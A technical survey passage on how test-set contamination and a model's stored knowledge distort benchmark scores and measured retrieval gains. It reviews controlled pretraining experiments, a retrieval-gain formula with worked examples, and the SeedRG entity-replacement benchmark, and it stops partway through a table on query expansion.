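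High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. Its confidence fell even when the added example was identical to the text it had to predict. The researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and treating outliers as suspicious.

The method would need changes for short factual questions. Ignoring the first ten tokens would discard the whole Higgins question, and many Natural Questions queries would have only a few tokens left. Labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" also lower the score if the training data didn't use them, so Zawalski and colleagues advise testing the question text alone. Leaving out the answer also prevents the model's knowledge of it from directly affecting the result.

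A high score doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Some instruction-tuned models may have been trained on the Natural Questions training split, so they could score high on the test split without having seen it.

Zawalski and colleagues tested more than 40 models with CoDeC, but did not include Natural Questions, TriviaQA or HotpotQA among their benchmarks. The closest benchmark they tried was FRAMES, a set of multi-step factual questions, where scores ranged from 4% to 37%. These scores give no sign that any of the models trained on FRAMES, but they don't measure how many of the answers the models already knew.

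## Controlled experiments on exposure during pretraining

Corpus searches and behavioural tests can suggest that a model saw a test question, but they can't show how much this changed its score. As *LeakScale* (2026) points out, a question may appear in the training data without affecting the model's answers. To measure the effect, researchers insert test questions into the training text, train a model on it, and compare its accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on similar questions they left out. If they choose at random which questions to insert, popularity and difficulty can't explain the difference, although they can explain an EPG.

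### Copies, model size and later training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text to which they had added multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and PIQA. They inserted each question with its correct answer between 4 and 144 times and left out another 10,000 questions. They first removed near-duplicates so that the questions they left out would not closely match the inserted ones.

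The table shows accuracy (%) after training on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget.

| Model size (weights) | Left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
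| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model and by nearly 16 for the largest. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, too little for the experiment to measure reliably.

Training on more text weakened the effect. With twice the standard amount of text, the smallest model scored 18 points higher on questions inserted 12 times than on those left out. With 15 times the standard amount, the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

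The model had forgotten the questions. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and then continued training on new text. After five times the standard amount of further training, even 144 copies gave no advantage. When they instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. Copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies bunched at the start or the end.

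The same thing happened in a larger model, OLMo-7B. Inserting four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through training raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. This kind of experiment measures only the effect of extra copies, because the model may have already seen the questions. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) states the same limit of its own SQuAD experiment.

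Bordt and colleagues also estimated forgetting in models that they couldn't afford to retrain. Training software usually shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), so the direct contribution of an early update fades. The fraction left between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1 - \gamma_i \lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. In their small models, forgetting was faster than this formula predicts. From the training settings of larger models, they estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%.

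These estimates are only partly reassuring for trivia questions. A popular question may appear on many quiz sites, so copies of it would recur throughout training, the pattern that had the strongest effect. Developers who fine-tune on a benchmark's training split also do so after pretraining, when little new text follows to dilute its effect.

### Long solutions and short answers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination on tests where models write their answers, which is harder than choosing among given options. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem test set, with a separate model for each number of copies.

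Accuracy stayed near the uncontaminated level up to about 10 copies and reached its ceiling at around 100. The models were reciting solutions, since accuracy in tests with up to 316 copies fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

Further training on new text again weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's training split made the test solutions more predictable for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but less predictable for models trained on more copies, which had partly forgotten the solutions. A drop in a benchmark score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the earlier score depended on memorization.

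The sampling temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of 0 it always picks the most likely. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models with up to 10 copies, but divided it by as much as 40 for heavily contaminated ones. One wrong token can throw off a recited solution, and longer solutions give more opportunities for an error. Schaeffer and colleagues model the loss at token $t$ of a memorized solution as

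$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the loss that remains however much of the solution the model has already written, $A$ is the extra loss at the start, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that extra loss fades. At a temperature of 1, the probability of reciting all $T$ tokens is then roughly

$$P(T) \approx \exp\!\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_t\right)$$

If the loss were 0.02 at every token, the model would reproduce a three-token answer 94% of the time and a 200-token solution 2% of the time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured accuracy of the largest model with 316 copies by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of about 400 tokens.

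By inference, answers of one to five words should need far fewer than 100 copies and should survive a higher temperature, but the experiment didn't test this. The formula also suggests that short answers may be harder to reproduce than their length implies, because loss is highest at the first tokens, which make up most of a short answer. If a model fails to produce "Jack", the rest of a memorized passage doesn't help it.

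*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from pairs of models that differed only in whether the researchers had inserted extra text into the training data. The inserted text included PopQA questions with their short answers, each repeated up to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy also rose slightly on PopQA questions that the researchers had left out, perhaps because the models had learned the format.

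The effect of a single copy is probably much smaller in current models. The 8-billion-weight Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 12 per weight, whereas Llama 3.1 8B trained on nearly 2,000 per weight. A version of the Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens needed more copies to memorize inserted text of nearly every kind. In smaller models that received the inserted text only in the first quarter of training, no memorization remained at the end.

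Hubble also trained a pair of models on reworded biographies of invented people and reworded MMLU questions. Given only a person's name, the 8B model picked out the right personal details more often than a model trained on many exact copies of the biographies. But neither model in the pair could answer the original MMLU questions. An 8B model with the same amount of training and no contamination scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, so this failure doesn't show that reworded questions are harmless. The biographies are the closer comparison for trivia questions, and they suggest that training on several wordings of a fact can raise closed-book accuracy even if the test question never leaked.

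In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the Hubble pairs to test methods for correcting contaminated scores. Removing the contaminated questions recovers the true score only if contamination is unrelated to difficulty. If harder questions leaked more often, the remaining questions are easier on average than the full set, so the corrected score is still too high.

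They propose that developers insert a few test questions into the pretraining data a known number of times and use them to calibrate a memorization detector. About 10 examples were enough. However, the detector may be weak. In the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.56 for PopQA questions inserted once, 0.72 for those inserted 16 times and 0.997 for those inserted 64 or 256 times.

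### Retrieving text that the model has already seen

Wikipedia is usually part of both a model's training data and the datastore, the collection that a retrieval system searches. If training on a page had the same effect as reading it during the test, retrieving that page would add nothing. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, tested this by controlling both the training data and the datastore.

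They trained models with the OLMo-2 design in six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. They then built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens, either from DCLM text held out of pretraining or from text the model had trained on. The same retriever supplied five passages for each question. The nine benchmarks were Natural Questions, SimpleQA (short factual questions), StrategyQA, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge.

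Their main measure was gold-answer perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference answer a higher probability. They fitted this formula to the results for held-out text:

$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

$$P = \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}} + L_0$$

- $L$ is the perplexity with retrieval, for a model with $n$ billion weights, $d$ billion pretraining tokens and a datastore of $r$ billion tokens.
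- $s$ is the number of pretraining tokens per weight, divided by 10.
- $P$ is the perplexity without retrieval. Its first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, at rates set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and $L_0$ is the level that remains. $A$ and $B$ set the sizes of those terms.
- $C$ sets the overall size of the improvement from retrieval.
- $\delta$ describes how the improvement changes with model size. If it is positive, smaller models improve more.
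- $\zeta$ describes how the improvement changes with pretraining tokens per weight. If it is positive, less-trained models improve more.
- $\eta$ sets how quickly the improvement grows with the datastore.

On Natural Questions, $\delta$ is 0.60 and $\zeta$ is 0.26. According to the formula, a model ten times larger, trained on the same number of tokens per weight, gets about 25% of the smaller model's improvement ($10^{-0.60} \approx 0.25$), and a model of the same size trained on ten times as many tokens per weight gets about 55%. On SimpleQA, the corresponding figures are 15% and 41%.

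The formula's average error was 6.3% on combinations of model size and training data left out of the fit. The researchers couldn't determine $\eta$ from the data, because even small datastores gave most of the improvement. At one datastore token per weight, the median improvement was already 91% of the largest observed.

To compare the two kinds of datastore, Singh, Yu and colleagues split the improvement from held-out text into two parts:

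$$L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{held-out}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{reused}})}_{\text{access benefit}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{reused}} - L_{\text{held-out}})}_{\text{novelty premium}}$$

The access benefit is the improvement from retrieving text that the model trained on, and the novelty premium is the extra improvement from retrieving text that it did not train on. If perplexity were 3.0 without retrieval, 2.6 with training text and 2.5 with held-out text, the access benefit would be 0.4 and the novelty premium 0.1, so retrieving training text would give 80% of the improvement from retrieving held-out text.

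In models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, reusing text preserved 72% to 92% of the improvement. The extra improvement from new text was largest in models with little training and generally approached zero as training per parameter increased.

Retrieving text that a model trained on can therefore still help, and overlap between the datastore and the pretraining data doesn't make a retrieval gain spurious. A model doesn't reliably recall everything in its training data, and a retrieved passage supplies the information directly. The overlap does change what the gain measures, because much of the gain may come from repeating information that was already in the pretraining data.

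The novelty premium probably understates the value of new facts. Both kinds of datastore came from the same web corpus, and web pages repeat each other, so many facts in the held-out text must also have been in the training text. A datastore about events after training ended could have a much larger premium.

The 72% to 92% range also applies to perplexity, and the results for accuracy can differ. Perplexity improved more for smaller and less-trained models on seven of the nine benchmarks. When the researchers fitted the same formula to error rates on six multiple-choice benchmarks, larger and more heavily trained models gained more on all six, reversing the perplexity result on five of them. Perplexity here depends only on the correct answer, whereas accuracy depends on whether that answer ranks above the alternatives. A passage about volcanoes might make several geological options more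 likely without changing which one ranks first.

The accuracy fits don't include Natural Questions or SimpleQA, because exact-match error on both was nearly constant. Retrieval did correct some individual answers. For example, when asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, a model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901 (correct) with it. But retrieved passages often covered the right topic without containing the answer, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from hints about the topic.

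### Models with more than 3 billion weights

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five larger models on 147 billion to 1.6 trillion tokens and let each search the datasets used for its pretraining. The table shows MMLU accuracy, and its last column gives an estimate of how many times more training computation each model would have needed to reach the same score without retrieval.

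| Weights | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Equivalent training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% | 2.9 times |

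Retrieval removed about 23% of the errors at every model size, but the gain more than halved between the smallest and largest models because the larger models had fewer errors to correct.

This seems to conflict with the finding that larger models gain more in accuracy. Both could be true if the gain first rises with size and then falls. Very small models may be unable to use the passages, while large ones already answer many of the questions. The two experiments used different benchmarks and retrieval systems, so this is only a plausible explanation.

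The datastores included some text the models had not been trained on. To check whether this mattered, Fang and colleagues gave the smallest model a datastore containing only the text it had trained on. It scored 58.6% on MMLU, retaining 83% of the gain from the full datastore. With the same datastore, it scored 33.9% on SimpleQA. Its SimpleQA score without retrieval was probably far lower, since Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 100 times as much text, scored 1.5% without it.

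Leaked questions in the datastore don't explain the MMLU gain. The researchers found 14.1% of MMLU in the datasets, but the gain barely changed when they removed every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with a test question. They didn't run this check on SimpleQA.

Heavy training doesn't remove the benefit of retrieval either. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.6% to 77.7% with retrieval, which removed 21% of its errors. Its training data isn't public, so some of the retrieved text may not have been in that data.

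No comparable experiment covers frontier models. One reason to expect retrieval to help them even with pages they trained on is that they store more facts than they can reliably recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had stored more than 95% of them, but the models often failed to recall rare facts or facts asked about in the reverse direction.

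But other methods can recover some of the same facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that reasoning before answering helps recall, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning does too, without teaching the model new facts. A frontier model trained to reason may therefore benefit less from retrieving familiar text than the models in these experiments did. Search raised DeepSeek's score by 0.6 points in Cai and colleagues' comparison, which fits this, but they could not control what DeepSeek had seen in training.

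## How stored knowledge changes the measured gain from retrieval

When a model has stored more of a benchmark's answers, its score with retrieval is higher and the measured gain from retrieval is smaller, even if the retriever and the model's reading ability stay the same.

### The gain formula

Three quantities determine the result of a test:

- $k$ is the model's closed-book accuracy.
- $r$ is its accuracy with retrieval on the questions that it missed from memory.
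- $h$ is the share of its correct answers from memory that retrieval spoils, for example because a passage about a different person with the same name misleads it.

With retrieval, the model keeps a share $1-h$ of the answers it knew and gets a share $r$ of the others right:

$$\text{open-book accuracy} = k(1-h) + (1-k)\,r$$

Subtracting $k$ gives the retrieval gain:

$$\text{retrieval gain} = (1-k)\,r - k\,h$$

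The first term is the share of questions that retrieval corrects, and the second is the share it turns from right to wrong. In the earlier hypothetical test of 200 questions, the model answered 70 correctly without retrieval. With the passages, it got 56 more right but missed 10 of the original 70. So $k$ is 0.35, $r$ is 56/130 or about 0.43, $h$ is 10/70 or about 0.14, and the formula gives the same gain of 23 points.

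The next table holds $r$ at 0.6 and $h$ at 0.05 and changes only how much the model knows.

| Closed-book accuracy | Open-book accuracy | Retrieval gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60 points |
| 20% | 67% | 47 points |
| 40% | 74% | 34 points |
| 60% | 81% | 21 points |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points |

When closed-book accuracy $k$ rises from 20% to 60%, the score with retrieval rises from 67% to 81%, but the gain falls from 47 to 21 points, even though retrieval works exactly as before. Each extra point of $k$ changes the score by $1-h-r$ points and lowers the gain by $r+h$ points. The gain becomes negative once $k$ exceeds $r/(r+h)$, about 92% here.

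The 21-point gain accurately describes that benchmark but is a poor guide to other uses. On a company's private documents, which the model couldn't answer questions about without retrieval, the gain could be closer to 60 points if the passages were equally easy to find and read.

### Measured values of r and h

Researchers need results for individual questions to calculate $r$ and $h$, because many pairs of values produce the same totals. The totals can still rule out some explanations. In Cai and colleagues' comparison of search agents, search added 12.8 points to Qwen3-32B's score but only 0.6 to DeepSeek's, which already knew more of the answers. If search spoiled none of Qwen's correct answers, Qwen's $r$ was about 16%. With the same $r$ and no spoiled answers, DeepSeek would have gained about 10 points, so its greater knowledge can't fully explain its smaller gain. Search must also have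 corrected a smaller share of DeepSeek's misses, spoiled some of its correct answers, or both.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) published the question-level breakdown needed for this calculation in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They introduced PopQA and tested a version of GPT-3 on it, with and without the top Wikipedia paragraph from Contriever, a vector-based retriever. The table gives the share of questions in each group and, in brackets, how often the retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer.

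| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong from memory | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

Closed-book accuracy was therefore 34%. Retrieval corrected 17 of every 66 misses ($r$ = 26%) and made 10 of every 34 correct answers wrong ($h$ = 29%), for a net gain of 7 percentage points.

The bracketed figures also show that answers were spoiled far more often when the paragraph didn't contain the answer. Of the questions GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval, it got about 7% wrong when the paragraph contained the answer and about two-thirds wrong when it didn't. So $h$ depends heavily on the retriever, and a better retriever both adds more correct answers and spoils fewer.

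Retrieval is less likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one in newer models. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on multi-step chemistry questions, first from memory and then with repeated retrieval. On average, models with retrieval got 6.7% of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory. The share ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large, so the 5% in the worked example is realistic for a strong model.

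Small models can do far worse with retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) applied the same formula to questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, $k$ was 18.5%, $r$ was 8.0% and $h$ was 51.2%, so retrieval lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Even when the model was given a passage containing the answer, $r$ was only 14.6% and $h$ was 41.6%, so accuracy rose by about 4 points.

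Pandey's test is an extreme case. Pandey compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each and searched only about 2% of Wikipedia. The top five passages contained the answer to 16% of the questions. Exact-match scoring also counted some correct but wordy answers as wrong. When Li and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, retrieval raised the 7B Qwen2.5 model's score on Natural Questions by 21.5 points.

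The instructions in the prompt also affect the measured gain. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects from memory. It scored about six points lower with retrieved passages because its prompt required it to answer only from them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without passages and replied "Not enough information" with them. Given three accurate but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With such a prompt, $h$ mostly measures how often the retriever fails to find a passage containing the answer.

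But good retrieval doesn't bring $h$ to zero. *IRB* (2026), which describes a method for generating factual benchmarks, reports that no model correctly answered all the ordinary questions for which it already knew the answer and the retriever found the right documents. Some of these losses may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

Retrieval can therefore raise the average score while making many answers worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) found a positive average gain on all three of its datasets, but retrieval lowered answer quality on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. The study graded answer quality instead of marking answers right or wrong, so this figure includes answers that got only slightly worse and isn't an estimate of $h$.

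### When r is not fixed

PopQA suggests that $r$ changes as the model learns more, although the worked example holds it constant. By the figures above, Contriever's top paragraph contained the answer for about 63% of the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval, but only 31% of those it missed, which are the questions where retrieval could help most.

A likely reason is that both memory and retrieval are worse on obscure subjects. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that vector-based retrievers do much worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities and work mainly for common entities seen in training. Retrievers can also be biased towards facts they have learned. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026), retrieval models scored a passage higher if it contained the usual answer, and this bias was stronger for answers the model had learned better. That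 correlation held even in a test where the passage with the usual answer was about the wrong relation.

The size of this effect depends on which answers the model learns. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions about popular subjects and 500 about obscure ones. Retrieval corrects 80% of the popular questions the model would otherwise miss and 40% of the obscure ones, but it also makes 5% of known answers wrong. The model at first knows 100 answers of each kind and then learns 400 more.

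| | Popular answers known | Obscure answers known | $r$ | Open-book accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | 60% | 67% | 47 points |
| After learning 200 of each kind | 300 | 300 | 60% | 81% | 21 points |
| After learning 400 popular answers | 500 | 100 | 40% | 73% | 13 points |

The second row resembles a leaked test file, which contains popular and obscure questions alike. If the model memorizes them equally well, $r$ stays constant and the simple example is accurate. The third row resembles fact exposure, because ordinary text repeats popular facts most often. The remaining questions are then hard to answer with or without retrieval, so the gain shrinks faster than in the simple example.

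This pattern doesn't appear in every dataset. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) scored retrievers separately on questions that Llama 3 8B could and could not answer. On Natural Questions, BM25 had an nDCG@10 (multiplied by 100) of 21.7 for the unknown questions and 19.9 for the known ones. The difference from PopQA may reflect the choice of subjects. Mallen and colleagues point out that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, whereas they built PopQA to cover a wide range of popularity.

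Exposure can also raise $r$. A model that cannot recall an answer may still recognize it in a passage because it has seen the fact before. The model would then count as not knowing the answer, although its stored knowledge helped it find the answer in the passage.

### The gain by popularity

Mallen and colleagues measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 PopQA questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from memory, barely more than a model with 6 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects, while retrieval helped most on obscure ones. A model with 2.7 billion parameters, using the Contriever retriever, beat GPT-3 without retrieval on those 4,000 questions. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

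The researchers then built a system that retrieves only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each type of question. The best version used Contriever for obscure subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background passage for the rest. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any system that treated all questions alike. This shows that retrieval had lowered accuracy on popular subjects enough to affect the overall score.

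*CRAG* (2024), a later benchmark, reports the same pattern with a newer model. Simple retrieval raised GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness score by 6 points on the least popular entities and 7 points on moderately popular ones, but lowered it by 4 points on the most popular.

Popularity still affects what more recent models know, though the effect varies by model. *ADAM* (2025), which tests knowledge of people's lives, reported that GPT-4's accuracy without retrieval rose from about 65% on the least known people to over 90% on the best known. Retrieval narrowed that difference without removing it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of facts about an entity that a model could recall. DeepSeek V3.2 recalled 35% for the least popular group and 47% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% for both. A single popularity threshold would therefore not suit every model.

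### Effects on the four comparisons

Stored knowledge distorts each of the four usual comparisons differently.

When researchers compare one model with and without retrieval, the open-book score overstates how well the system would do on unfamiliar facts, and the gain understates how much retrieval would help with them. Both errors grow with $k$, which varies widely between datasets. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports closed-book accuracy above 60% on TriviaQA for every model it tested, but generally low accuracy on Natural Questions. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model answered 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions from memory, but almost none of the questions in a version of BrowseComp.

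For two retrievers with the same backbone, the difference in scores is

$$(1-k)(r_1 - r_2) + k(h_2 - h_1)$$

If both retrievers spoil the same share of answers, the second term is zero and stored knowledge shrinks the difference. A retriever with an $r$ of 60% beats one with 50% by 8 points when $k$ is 20%, but by only 4 points when $k$ is 60% and about 3 points when $k$ is 67%, the figure for the HotpotQA questions above.

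However, a worse retriever usually also spoils more of the answers the model already knows. If the second retriever spoils 15% and the first 5%, the first retriever's lead is 10 points at any value of $k$. Stored knowledge then doesn't shrink the lead, because the retrievers also differ on questions the model could answer alone. So the usual claim that memory makes retrievers look alike holds only if the backbone can ignore bad passages.

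A small difference between retrievers doesn't prove that the backbone knew the answers. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found that changing the retrieval setup almost always mattered less than changing the backbone. A backbone that already knew most of the answers (high $k$) would produce this result, but so would passages that rarely help, which would make $r$ low for every retriever.

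When two language models use the same retriever, the one that makes worse use of the retrieved text can still score higher because it has more stored knowledge. Suppose that model A answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, and that retrieval corrects 50% of its wrong answers. Model B answers only 20% correctly without retrieval, but retrieval corrects 70% of its wrong answers. If retrieval also makes 5% of each model's correct answers wrong, A scores 77% with retrieval and B scores 75%. On questions that neither model can answer without retrieval, B would score 70% and A would score 50%.

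The last comparison is between a smaller model with retrieval and a larger one without it. Each point of $k$ adds a full point to the larger model's score but only $1-h-r$ points to the smaller model's, since retrieval would have supplied many of the same answers. Suppose a small model with a $k$ of 20% scores 67% with retrieval and a large model scores 45% from memory. If leaked questions add 20 points to each model's closed-book accuracy, the scores become 74% and 65%, and retrieval's lead falls from 22 to 9 points. Repeated questions had a similar effect in the 2020 comparison of RAG and T5 on Natural Questions.

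### Replacing the entities in a benchmark

Liu and colleagues, who had found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer many HotpotQA questions without documents, developed SeedRG to remove that advantage. It turns existing questions into new ones about unfamiliar entities:

1. A language model extracts a graph of the entities in a question and its supporting documents, with the relations between them.
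2. It replaces each entity with another of the same type that models are unlikely to know, in the question, the answer and the documents.
3. It extracts a new graph, and the software rejects the question if the structure has changed.
4. It tries to answer the new question three times without documents. If any response contains the answer, the software rejects the question and tries other replacements.

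For example, a question about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band became one about "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changed from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh. When the researchers just asked a model to write new questions, it often wrote about familiar subjects, such as the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. The three test models could answer 18% to 53% of these questions from memory.

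The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to generate the questions from 74 HotpotQA questions, 70 questions from a dataset they label WikiHop, and 100 from QASC, a multiple-choice science test. They compared four retrieval systems. HippoRAG and GraphRAG build a graph of the facts in the documents, OGRAG organizes the documents using a scheme of concepts written by experts, and SemanticRAG is an ordinary vector search.

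The table compares the original questions with the new ones. "Gold" is accuracy with the gold evidence, and the spread is the difference between the best and worst retrieval systems.

| Original → new | Closed-book (%) | Gold (%) | HippoRAG gain (points) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: GPT-5 | 50.0 → 1.4 | 83.8 → 43.2 | 36.5 → 45.9 | 2.7 → 17.6 |
| HotpotQA: Claude | 45.9 → 13.5 | 93.2 → 73.0 | 48.7 → 58.1 | 9.4 → 10.8 |
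| HotpotQA: Gemini | 31.1 → 4.1 | 81.1 → 51.4 | 48.6 → 50.0 | 9.4 → 16.3 |
| WikiHop: GPT-5 | 62.9 → 11.4 | 82.9 → 57.1 | 27.1 → 44.3 | 18.6 → 10.0 |
| WikiHop: Claude | 38.6 → 12.9 | 92.9 → 78.6 | 57.1 → 58.5 | 18.6 → 8.5 |
| WikiHop: Gemini | 40.0 → 5.7 | 81.4 → 57.1 | 44.3 → 48.6 | 17.2 → 14.3 |

Closed-book accuracy fell sharply in every case, which was the main aim. The stated reduction of at least 78% is slightly too high for Claude, whose accuracy fell by 71% on HotpotQA and 67% on WikiHop. In all six rows, HippoRAG's score fell but the gain from using it rose, as the formula predicts when $k$ drops.

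Liu and colleagues argue that stored knowledge hides differences between retrieval systems and that SeedRG reveals them, but the results are mixed. With SeedRG, the spread between systems widened for all three models on HotpotQA but narrowed for all three on WikiHop. They also state that the systems are within 3 points of each other on the original HotpotQA, which is true only for GPT-5.

HippoRAG also beats OGRAG and GraphRAG on the original questions in all six combinations of model and dataset, although Liu and colleagues say that the original benchmarks don't show this lead. When Claude answers the new HotpotQA questions, HippoRAG only ties with GraphRAG.

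The formula may explain the WikiHop result. With GPT-5, GraphRAG scored 71.4%, far below the other retrieval systems, while the model alone scored 62.9%. If GraphRAG's passages led GPT-5 to miss many questions it could answer without them, the model's high closed-book accuracy would have widened the spread between systems. The published totals are not enough to confirm this.

The samples are also small. One question changes a score by about 1.4 points on HotpotQA and WikiHop, so the wider spread for Claude on HotpotQA comes from a single question. The increase in spread for GPT-5, from 2 questions to 13, is harder to attribute to chance. Across four regenerations of the WikiHop set, the same systems ranked best and worst with GPT-5, but a different sample of original questions might change the order.

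A bigger problem is that accuracy with gold evidence fell. On the original HotpotQA, GPT-5 must have answered at least 68% of the questions it didn't know when given the gold evidence. If the new questions were equally hard to answer from the evidence, it should have scored about 68% on them too, but it scored 43.2%. Claude and Gemini also scored well below the values predicted this way. The replacement therefore changed $r$ as well as $k$, so the new spread doesn't isolate the effect of stored knowledge.

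One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini introduced inconsistencies when it rewrote the documents. The filter may also have removed easy questions, such as those with only two plausible answers, or the models may have used partial knowledge to read the original passages. Liu and colleagues take the matching graphs as evidence that difficulty stayed the same. In their supporting experiment, rewiring the graphs lowered accuracy, which shows that structure affects difficulty but doesn't rule out other factors.

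SeedRG also gives a real example of two backbones switching rank. GPT-5 beat Gemini with every retrieval system on the original HotpotQA, but on the new questions Gemini beat GPT-5 with every system, by five to eight questions out of 74. GPT-5 had a larger advantage from memory to lose, although it was also worse at using the rewritten documents.

### When the model helps write the query

In all of these comparisons, the retriever receives the same query regardless of how much the model knows. With query expansion, the query depends on what a language model knows, because the model first writes a passage that might answer the question and the retriever uses that passage to find real documents. The passage may contain errors, but in theory it still resembles the right document more than a short question does.

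Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested two common methods. Query2doc adds the generated passage to the original query, which they repeated five times to keep it prominent, and searches with BM25. HyDE converts the query $q$ and the passage $d$ into vectors with an embedding model $g$ and searches with their average:

$$v = \frac{g(q) + g(d)}{2}$$

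If a model knows who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, the passage it writes for the retriever will name Jack Higgins, and the retriever can look for pages that mention both. Stored knowledge then makes retrieval look better than it would on unfamiliar facts, although it otherwise makes the measured gain from retrieval look smaller. If the same model also writes the answer, the better retrieval adds little to its accuracy, because it could have answered anyway. But if a weaker model writes the answer, its score rises too, and readers may credit the search method rather than the first model's knowledge. Search agents can also put remembered answers into their queries.

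Yoon and colleagues studied fact verification, the task of finding evidence for a claim and judging whether it is true. They used seven language models and three datasets: FEVER (claims about Wikipedia), SciFact (scientific claims) and AVeriTeC (claims checked on the web). They counted a claim as "matched" if the gold evidence implied at least one sentence in the passage the model generated, excluding sentences that only repeated the claim. They used GPT-4o-mini to make these judgments. Between 28% and 84% of claims were matched, depending on the model, method and dataset.

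The table gives recall@5, the share of gold evidence found among the first five results, when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

| | No expansion, all claims | Expansion, all claims | Expansion, matched | Expansion, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
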